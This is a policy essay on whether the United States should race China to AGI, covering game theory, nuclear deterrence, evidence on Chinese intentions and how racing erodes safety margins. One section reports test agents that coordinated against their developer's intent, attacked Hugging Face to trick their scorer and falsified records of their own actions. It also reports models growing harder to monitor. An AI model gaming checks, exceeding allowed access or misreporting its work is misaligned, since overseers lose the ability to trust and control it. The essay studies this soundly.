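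For example, suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and the careful country has a 25% chance of coming first. Speeding up is then worth 0.25 × 8, or 2. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is 1, but not if it is 3. But a single racer imposes the whole cost, so once the rival accelerates, joining in adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers created more risk than one.

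They also consider a version with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. As in the earlier example, the shared cost is 1 and the temptation exceeds it by 1. Each country sticks to one strategy throughout. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable as long as the careful path earns about 0.11 more per round than breaking away would. If the chance is 50%, the careful path has to earn 1 more. Countries can therefore sustain restraint more easily while AGI seems some way off. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

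Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue for the stag hunt on different grounds. They argue that many people can use the same AI model at once, so one country's use doesn't leave less for another. Their "stag" is partly the commercial benefit to both countries and partly the mistakes they avoid by talking, such as escalation based on an exaggerated threat. This is a reasonable picture of trade in today's AI, but it doesn't answer someone who expects AGI to let one country dominate the other, because two countries that share a model still can't both dominate each other. They also give no payoffs, and whether a game is a stag hunt depends on how the players rank the results, not on whether they can share the product.

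All these models treat a country as a single player, but companies do most of the work of building AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition between firms and finds that above a certain market size, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. If a government decides to hold back, its companies may therefore race anyway unless it changes their incentives.

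### Whether the first AGI would bring domination

The scores for racing alone and for being left behind depend on whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it could, because progress might be continuous, which would leave the closest rival only slightly behind. If AI capability were measured in levels, a country at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so the leader would have to open a large gap and keep it.

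Rivals can try to close that gap by learning from the leader's published work, training on its models' outputs or stealing the models themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale. Only the top level could withstand a major state's highest-priority operations, and observers generally put AI companies at level two or three. A country that couldn't catch up might turn to sabotage or even missile strikes on data centres. None of these methods is certain to work, but the leader would have to stop them all.

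In Perry World House's collection, the political scientist James Fearon writes that AGI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of America's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker side that cares more can outbid a stronger one.

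To escape nuclear deterrence, a country with AGI would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. Cyberattacks would probably disable command systems only temporarily. The defender could also add decoys, or hide weapons on the seabed or inside the attacker's own country. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

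Fearon admits that he has no good answer if AGI could brainwash a country's leaders, and he takes no position on the danger from AI systems acting on their own. His argument also applies only to countries with nuclear weapons. A large lead in AI might still matter a great deal in a conventional war over Taiwan. But his argument is strong against the main fear behind the race, that China would dominate the United States, because the United States would still have its nuclear weapons if it came second.

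But even a false belief in decisive advantage could be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues point out that countries afraid of a first strike might be quick to attack in a crisis, whether or not the fear was justified. AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it gave neither side the power to win.

Supporters of racing can best reply by pointing to recursive self-improvement. Rendall and colleagues quote an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down, "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely". At that speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old rate. A stolen model would soon be out of date, and the leader could use its AI to improve its own security. The gap between level 30 and level 15 might open up before the rival had time to react.

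*Against the singularity hypothesis* rejects this picture, arguing that its growth assumptions lack support. The doubling of speed that METR estimates at Anthropic makes that scepticism harder to sustain, but it is far from an explosion. Five years of extra progress also might not be enough to find every submarine. The United States is far more than five years ahead of North Korea, yet Fearon sees no sign that this lead has given it much power to coerce the Kim regime.

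Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have another answer, which holds even if an intelligence explosion is likely. A country gains a decisive advantage only if someone controls the leading AI, and an explosion makes control harder to keep. Katzke and Futerman's argument about rapid progress supports the same conclusion. If AI improves fast enough to make first place decisive, supporters of racing can count a higher score for racing alone, but they must also count the greater danger, which lowers the score for a mutual race, perhaps below the score for losing.

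Supporters of racing could still argue that alignment is easy enough to maintain through an intelligence explosion, perhaps because automated researchers would work on it as fast as on everything else. That case for racing would be consistent, but it rests on a claim about alignment that the rivalry with China gives no reason to believe.

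## Judging whether China is racing

If the contest is a stag hunt, the United States has to find out what China is doing before it can choose. Much of what people say about China doesn't help, because Beijing would fund chips, publish plans and praise its AI companies whether it was racing to AGI or only wanted a richer country. The useful evidence is anything China would do only if it were racing.

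### What a race would look like

A government that was short of chips and in a hurry to build AGI would concentrate its chips in one project or a few. It would probably also hide the work, restrict its scientists' movements and stop its developers from giving away their best models. It might set AGI as a national target, and it would waive safety rules that slowed the work.

Concentrated compute is the strongest of these signs because it is expensive and takes chips away from other uses of AI. Stated targets are weaker evidence, since a government can announce a goal without pursuing it or pursue one in secret. Travel limits may only mean that officials fear losing staff to foreign companies. Waiving safety rules comes closest to the definition of racing, but outsiders often can't tell whether anyone enforced the rules before.

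### What Beijing has written and done

China's main planning documents are mostly about using AI. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and devotes a chapter to computing power. The goal with a deadline is to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. On AGI, the planners wrote only that China would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which Transformer takes as a sign that Beijing hasn't committed to any approach. The government's AI Plus plan for spreading AI through industry doesn't mention AGI. The Chinese term for AGI is also less dramatic, because it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

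Writers in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, sound more combative. Yu Xiaohui (2026), who heads a state research institute, reported there that Xi Jinping considers faster AI development a strategic question for China. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) placed China in the "first tier" of AI powers. This language reflects the government's desire to lead, but Chinese officials have talked this way about many technologies.

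Beijing's approach to chips is better evidence. Transformer found no concerted move to centralise compute. Brookings reports that after Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports of it to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected AGI within two years, and expected whoever built it to dominate, would be unlikely to limit imports of chips better than its own companies could make, but it might do so if it were preparing for a much longer race.

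Spending also suggests that China is not racing, though less clearly. Four American companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, while the Chinese developer Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total. But Chinese companies have less money and can buy fewer chips, so the gap may reflect those limits more than a lack of interest in racing.

China's leading developers also continue to publish their models. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes JPMorgan's assessment that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came close to the American frontier while remaining free to download. A state that hoped to dominate its rivals with a secret system would be unlikely to let them have each new model. But openness suits a country that is behind and wants customers, and Beijing could end it once a model seemed too valuable to share.

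The evidence on staff movement has shifted towards racing. In September 2026 China imposed exit bans on people who officials think would endanger its industry or technology by travelling, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Later that month Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission for even a short trip abroad. Beijing had been restricting travel by leading specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since the start of the year. It had previously applied such limits to university researchers, nuclear scientists and staff of state companies, according to 정's *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (2026). One would expect a racing state to treat AI engineers like nuclear scientists. But the restrictions also have an ordinary explanation, which is that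 officials grew more afraid of losing technology and talent after Meta bought the Chinese start-up Manus for $2 billion, a deal Beijing made Meta undo.

There is little sign that Beijing has waived safety rules. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke described the opposite trend in The Wire China in 2025. The government was working on a general AI law, and the Party had proposed an oversight system for AI security. Much of this concern is about political control. China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that AI could threaten "ideological security", and VandeHei concluded that rogue AI did not much worry the regime. That conclusion became harder to maintain two months later, when *Qiushi* warned on 16 November that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*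 (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The state-run China Daily had already published a researcher's case for going slowly, *Superintelligence development* (2026). The *Qiushi* article did not call for a slowdown, though, and it may express only the journal's view.

### Several races at once

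Brookings describes separate races for efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical things. To save compute, Alibaba stores its Qwen models' parameters in less precise numbers, which can halve the memory the models need. To win users, companies give models away and sell services around them. Chinese companies are also expanding robotaxi services and trying to mass-produce humanoid robots.

Robotaxis and free models are little evidence either way about whether China is racing to AGI. A focus on efficiency is more ambiguous, because a developer that gets more out of each chip can also get closer to AGI with the chips it has. If Chinese companies emphasize efficiency mainly because they are short of advanced chips, getting more chips could change their behavior even if their goals stayed the same.

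### The case that China is racing, or soon will be

Several Chinese companies say that they want AGI. Brookings names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions to its account. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers as trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. jacquesthibs reports that by November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

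Supporters of racing can fairly argue that this should count. In the United States, too, companies are building AGI, while the government helps and sometimes interferes. And Beijing has unusual power over its companies, as Meta's experience showed. It could order several of them to combine their chips and staff, perhaps within weeks.

Some analysts think Beijing has been in this race for years. Herman, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, traces its obsession with AI to AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Chinese champion at Go in 2017. More than 280 million people in China had watched it beat a South Korean champion the year before. Herman argues that China wants AI for social control and to remake the world in its own image. Those goals are a reason to fear Chinese AI, but a government could pursue them without trying to reach AGI first.

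VandeHei comes closer to giving a motive for racing, writing that both governments believe the country with the most powerful AI will win the coming decades. VandeHei also puts China only about half a year behind. A government that believes this and is that close might keep up for now and sprint later. The *Qiushi* article could encourage this as easily as caution, because an official who believes an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity may also believe it could make one country dominant.

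Overall, the evidence suggests that the Chinese state is competing hard in AI without racing to AGI, while some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. This conclusion is more certain as a description of 2026 than as a forecast for 2028.

### Where the race narrative came from

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in *The most dangerous fiction* (2026), quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *When the chips are down* (2026), which he wrote with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines technology companies' part in this. Much of Transformer's history draws on that paper.

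Companies have cited competition with China to ask for different things. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would put America behind Chinese competitors. Scale AI and Palantir cited China in arguing for a larger military AI budget, and both won large Pentagon contracts. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan, in support of requests that included looser copyright rules for training data.

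Transformer accepts that some of these people believed what they were saying. It also discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, supported some of the think tanks that Transformer credits with shaping the Biden administration's ideas about AGI.

Other researchers spread the responsibility more widely. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) puts more weight on state actors and policy pundits who see AI as a matter of national security. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares official and public reactions to DeepSeek's R1 model in both countries. American politicians called R1 a "Sputnik moment", while China's state news agency celebrated it as having put China in the lead. Liu and Widder describe a loop in which people use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite those measures as proof of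 the race.

This history is a good reason to distrust American companies as witnesses about China, but it can't show what China is doing.

### How Chinese commentators read the slowdown debate

When Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, some Chinese commentators saw an attempt to hold China back. Qi collected their reactions in the state-run *Global Times*. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, thought Americans were assuming that others would treat them the way Americans would treat others.

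These quotations show what a state newspaper wanted to tell its readers, and Xi's advisers may think differently. But the suspicion has a basis, because Amodei asked for tighter chip controls in the same letter. A Chinese reader could therefore take the whole proposal as a plan to preserve America's lead.

### Two ways to be wrong

The United States could fail to see that China is racing to AGI, or it could wrongly assume that China is racing and provoke it to start. If it missed a race, it would lose time and perhaps its lead, and the loss could be permanent if the first AGI brought a decisive strategic advantage. Provoking a race would increase the risk of an AI catastrophe and could also spread the conflict. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that a cornered China would look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Provoking a race would also weaken the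 people in China who want caution. Transformer reports that at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the US AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard to argue for guardrails in China.

Let p be the probability that China is racing, M the harm from missing a race, and F the harm from a false alarm. Treating China as racing leads to less expected harm when p is greater than F / (F + M). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If missing a race is four times as harmful, the threshold falls to 20%. But M depends on how late the United States notices a race. If good intelligence reduced M to equal F, the threshold would rise back to 50%, so better monitoring of China makes it safer to wait.

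*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that supporters of racing often reply that China would race anyway. If that is true, a false alarm would not provoke China into racing, and F is small. But the evidence from 2026 suggests that the Chinese government has not yet decided whether to race, so F may be large.

Washington has raised such a false alarm before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. The next year, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Analysts could see little of the Soviet Union, so they based the estimate on how many missiles its industry could build if Moscow made them a high enough priority. Nikita Khrushchev helped to mislead them by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted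 more missiles, favoured the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, after seeing photographs from the first spy satellites, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, which put the United States ahead.

Even after the correction, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for Soviet weakness in long-range ones, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The race that Americans had wrongly feared in 1958 was real ten years later, though the false alarm was at most one cause, because Moscow had its own reasons to build missiles.

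The analysts' main mistake was to treat what the Soviets could build as evidence of what they were building. Someone who concludes that China is racing to AGI because it has engineers, power stations and ambitious executives is making the same mistake. AI is also harder to check, because satellites can find large data centres but, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capabilities the way they can count missiles.

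Intelligence can also underestimate a rival's progress. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

### Signs that should change the judgement

An order to pool chips should count as the strongest evidence that China is racing to AGI. If Beijing told Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to hand much of their compute to one project, leaving less for their paying customers, that would be hard to explain as ordinary industrial policy. A sudden end to the limits on Nvidia imports would also suggest racing, especially if the chips went to one or two developers.

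Another warning sign would be if several Chinese developers stopped publishing weights and technical papers at about the same time, and their best-known researchers stopped appearing in public. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov drew a similar inference in 1942, when he noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be working on a bomb. If only one company stopped releasing its weights, that would be much weaker evidence, since it might simply want to charge for its models.

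Changes in official language are stronger evidence that China is racing when they come with money and deadlines. Another *Qiushi* article about commanding heights should barely affect the assessment, but it should shift considerably if a Party document set a date for AGI or described it as the key to military superiority, or if a favoured developer were exempted from safety review.

If Beijing relaxed its travel curbs, that would be evidence that China is not racing. Delaying a leading Chinese model because it had failed a safety test would be especially persuasive evidence.

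## How racing adds risk, and how to rate a strategy

The payoff tables were based on the assumption that a race to AGI makes a catastrophe more likely. Racing does this by taking time away from testing, research and diplomacy, and by frightening the other side.

### Being able to stop

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out a simple model of safe development that places all AI systems on a single scale of power. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range. Safety research extends the range, capability research advances the frontier, and the developer uses risk evaluation to find out where each one is.

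Suppose a developer has a model at level 6, can safely handle models up to level 7, and is about to train one at level 8. If its evaluators notice the problem, the developer can wait until safety research catches up. Carlsmith calls this ability "capability restraint". A developer that can't wait because a rival would overtake it will build the level 8 model even if its evaluators notice the problem.

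Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the model to argue against racing. Much technical safety research evaluates risk, for example by testing for dangerous abilities or auditing for hidden aims, and a bad result is useful only if the developer can act on it. Racing makes it harder for developers to act, so it makes much of the research that supporters of racing count on for safety less useful.

The single scale is a simplification, since the same model might be harmless as a translator but dangerous with access to a company's servers. Each developer also has its own frontier and its own safety range, so a careful developer can still suffer from another's mistakes. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, though he says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that he speaks only for himself.

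### What doubling the pace does

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of AI development, safety researchers will have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

Suppose, for example, that a developer employs 100 safety researchers and releases a new generation every year, and that extending the safety range by one level takes 80 researcher-years. At the normal pace, the developer has 100 researcher-years per generation, which is enough. At double the pace it has 50, so the safety range rises by about 0.6 of a level for each level the frontier rises. A developer that started with a margin of one and a half levels would use it up in four generations, or two years.

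The developer could keep up by employing 160 researchers, but some work, such as watching how an agent behaves over several weeks, doesn't go faster with more people. A race also gives the developer a reason to move staff and chips from safety research to capabilities.

Users also have less time with each generation of models. A hospital or power company that gets a new model every six months instead of every year spends more of its time relying on a system whose faults it hasn't discovered. That raises the risk of accidents even if every model is aligned with what its users want.

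### Why competitors skimp on safety

A developer might know all this and still go ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, explains why with an early mathematical model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

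A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by d. The leader chooses a safety level s, which is the probability of avoiding disaster. The other team can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it, where e is the enmity between the teams. Or it can cut its own safety to just below s − d and win, which is worth about s − d. It will accept defeat only if s is no higher than d / e, so that is the highest safety level at which the leader still wins. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity cuts that chance to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the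 leader can take every precaution and still win.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that, in their model, more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks helps a team more than skill does. More surprisingly, knowing the teams' skill levels can also increase it. Suppose two bitter rivals have skill levels drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either skill level, the chance of disaster is 50%. If both skill levels are public, the average chance rises to 67%, because a leader that knows its lead is narrow has to give up nearly all its precautions.

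This seems compatible with the earlier conclusion that better monitoring of China makes it safer to wait. Monitoring helps the United States find out whether China is racing at all, whereas every team in the 2016 model is already racing. Once both countries are racing, it may be dangerous for them to know that they are only a few months apart.

The model shows that a race can lead well-informed teams to take risks that none of them would take alone, but its percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts. It assumes that safety is purely a handicap, while in practice some safety work makes a product easier to sell, such as preventing an agent from deleting customers' files.

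### How a race could lead to war

A race could also cause a war before anyone builds AGI, if a state that fears domination attacks first. Suppose it expects a war today to leave it with half of what is in dispute, minus losses equal to 20% of the total, for a net 30%. If it expects to get only 10% once its rival has AGI, attacking now is better than waiting. Both sides would do better to split the stakes without fighting, but the state that is about to become stronger would struggle to convince the other that it will keep the deal once it could take more.

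A deliberate invasion is unlikely because a war between nuclear powers could destroy more than everything in dispute is worth. Sabotage or a strike on data centres would seem less risky, but either could escalate.

Rendall and colleagues add that two countries may disagree about which is stronger, for instance because a secret cyberattack has weakened one side. Both might then enter a war expecting to win.

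Faster military systems would also leave leaders less time to decide whether a warning is real, or to call the other side. Governments might respond by handing more decisions to machines. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launches, and think automation might appeal most to a weaker state that is losing ground. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues that found worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation in the language models of the time. Those models are now old, so the experiment gives armed forces more reason to test today's models for the problem than to conclude that they have it.

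Solving alignment would not remove all these dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe:

- misaligned AI takes over
- someone misuses an AGI that does what it is told
- a state starts a preventive war
- a series of smaller shocks brings society down
- people gradually hand power to AI systems

If each of the five risks had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Perfect alignment would remove the risk of misalignment and leave about 19%. Someone who thinks misalignment accounts for most of the danger would expect a much larger reduction, but would still need a way to address the other four risks.

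### AI research is already speeding up

AI development can accelerate without the United States declaring a race. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's November estimate that Anthropic's scores on a capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

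Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected less, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

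The doubled pace in the earlier example is therefore close to what METR thinks is happening at one company. But the cause of the speed-up matters, because AI that speeds up capability research could speed up safety research too. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates how much extra labour the acceleration implies. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In this model, doubling overall progress would take roughly four to nine times as much research labour, and perhaps ten times now that researchers have used up the easier ideas.

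The best reply to the doubling argument is that faster development might be no less safe if safety researchers got the same help. In Cotra's model, four times the labour doubles the pace of research if compute stays the same, which exactly makes up for having half the time. Ten times the labour would produce about 1.6 times as much safety research per generation as before, even in half the time. But this reply assumes that safety work gets its full share of the AI labour, which a race makes less likely, and that people can tell whether the AI has done the safety work honestly.

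### Agents that cheated, and models that are harder to watch

An incident in July 2026 casts doubt on that second assumption. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, and some of their tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

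The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. They did this even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An automated safety researcher that behaved like this might report that it had solved a problem when it had only cheated on the test.

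OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal prototype that the company did not plan to release, so even a careful check before release would have come too late. In Carlsmith's terms, the frontier had passed the safety range while the model was still inside the lab.

The incident doesn't prove that racing causes such failures, because a slow developer could also have set up its test badly. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, calls it a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. That is a guess about future capabilities, and Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, though he admits that Anthropic has had similar, less severe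 incidents.

Developers can catch such behaviour by having another AI monitor an agent's actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked how well this could work on frontier models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. For instance, models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. This makes risks harder to evaluate while development is speeding up.

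Warnings can also come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months later. If development has doubled in speed, as much progress happens in four months as used to happen in eight.

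Developers and testers showed in 2026 that they could slow down or pause. OpenAI slowed its frontier development after the attack, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own agents acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening the agents' internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran. A government that believed a few weeks might decide who dominates the world would find such a pause much harder to accept.

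### Does safety research need a faster frontier?

Some safety researchers agree that their work requires studying advanced models. Sam Bowman of Anthropic wrote in *The Checklist* (2024) that his team's safety work depended largely on access to frontier technology. If a developer fell far behind, its researchers might work on problems that the newest models no longer had.

Amodei accepts this argument for the past. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have plenty to study. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

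Someone could make the same argument every year, since researchers can always learn something new from the next generation of models. But they need time with each generation as well as access to it. The argument supports moving to the next generation once they have learned most of what they can from the current one, and that timing has little to do with how close China is. A country can also stay near the frontier without racing.

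Some of the work doesn't depend on better models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that legislatures need time to debate, and that the US and China would have to negotiate any agreement that gave the loser of a race less reason to attack. A race leaves less time for debate and negotiation. It also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

### Five questions to ask about any strategy

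These mechanisms suggest five questions to ask about any plan for competing with China:

1. Does it advance frontier capability?
2. Does it shorten testing?
3. Does it put unreliable systems where errors kill?
4. Does it make the rival more fearful?
5. Can it be reversed?

Each answer should compare the plan with what would happen without it. A subsidy advances the frontier a lot if it brings the next generation of models forward by six months, but very little if companies would have built the same models anyway. The Hugging Face attack shows that the question about testing must include models that a developer uses only internally. The answer to the third question depends on what happens if the system is wrong and whether a person would have time to notice. The rival's fear depends on how the plan looks from Beijing, which may have little to do with what Washington intends.

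A plan is reversible if a government could abandon it after new evidence and end up roughly where it started. Reversibility matters most when officials are unsure of their answers to the other questions.

Racing to AGI gets these ratings:

| Question | Racing to AGI | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it advance frontier capability? | Yes, that is its purpose | Technical limits that money and effort can't overcome |
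| Does it shorten testing? | Yes, whenever testing would cost the lead | A lead so large that the country can afford to wait |
| Does it put unreliable systems where errors kill? | Probably, but it doesn't have to | A firm rule that keeps new models out of such uses until they pass separate tests |
| Does it make the rival more fearful? | Yes, if the rival believes AGI brings domination | Convincing limits on what the winner could do |
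| Can it be reversed? | Only partly, and less so as time passes | An early decision to stop, before the rival has responded |

The third rating is the most debatable, because a government could race to build AGI in a laboratory and still keep it out of hospitals and weapons. But if officials believe that a few months' lead could be decisive, they will be tempted to use each new model as soon as it is ready, since an unused lead gives them no advantage over China.

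Racing is only partly reversible. A government can cancel contracts and switch off data centres, but it can't make researchers forget what they have discovered, recover a stolen model, or cancel the programme that its rival started in response. That programme may continue for years after the original fear has gone.

The ratings shouldn't be added up, because one very bad answer can matter more than four good ones. They also cover only the risks, so a government still has to weigh them against the danger of losing to China.

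## Competing through adoption across the economy

A country can compete in AI by adopting it widely across its economy, without advancing the frontier. The best-known theory supporting this approach comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that major technologies change the balance of power mainly through wide adoption, and that it matters much less which country invents them or dominates the industry that makes them.

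### Ding's theory

Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and work well alongside other inventions. Adopting these technologies widely might do more for a country's rise than dominating the newest "leading sectors", which is the usual explanation. Suppose one country raises productivity by 10% a year in a new industry that makes up 3% of its economy. That adds 0.3% a year to its overall productivity. A rival that gains only 1% a year, but across 60% of its economy, adds 0.6%.

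Wide adoption is slow because companies have to reorganize their work around the new technology. When factories first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had stood and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Such changes require many competent engineers. Ding therefore puts most weight on "skill infrastructure", the education and training that produce them. In Britain's industrial revolution this included evening lectures at mechanics' institutes, and in the computer age it meant university degrees in computer science.

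### Why Japan didn't overtake the United States

Japan is a good test of the theory because the two views predict opposite results. In the 1980s Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and made most of the world's memory chips. By the early 1990s Japan's GDP per head had reached about 85% of the American level and its total GDP about 71%. Japan then fell back, whereas the leading-sector view predicts that it should have overtaken the United States.

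Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss Ding's explanation in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews with a reply by Ding. Computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, while in Japan they did too little to change services, where most people work. Ding credits America's broader training in software engineering and supports this with a statistical comparison of many countries. The timing of American productivity growth also fits, with output per hour rising by roughly 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995 and about twice as fast over the following decade.

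One of the reviewers, David Kang, thinks Japan was too small and too unwilling to reform. China, with four times America's population, could match American GDP with a quarter of America's output per head. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and prefers a measure that combines GDP with GDP per head. Multiplying the two gives Japan at its peak about 60% of the American score, and gives China, with about 65% of American GDP, only about 10%. By this measure Japan was a real contender, but China is a much weaker rival than Japan was, a conclusion few people in the Pentagon would accept.

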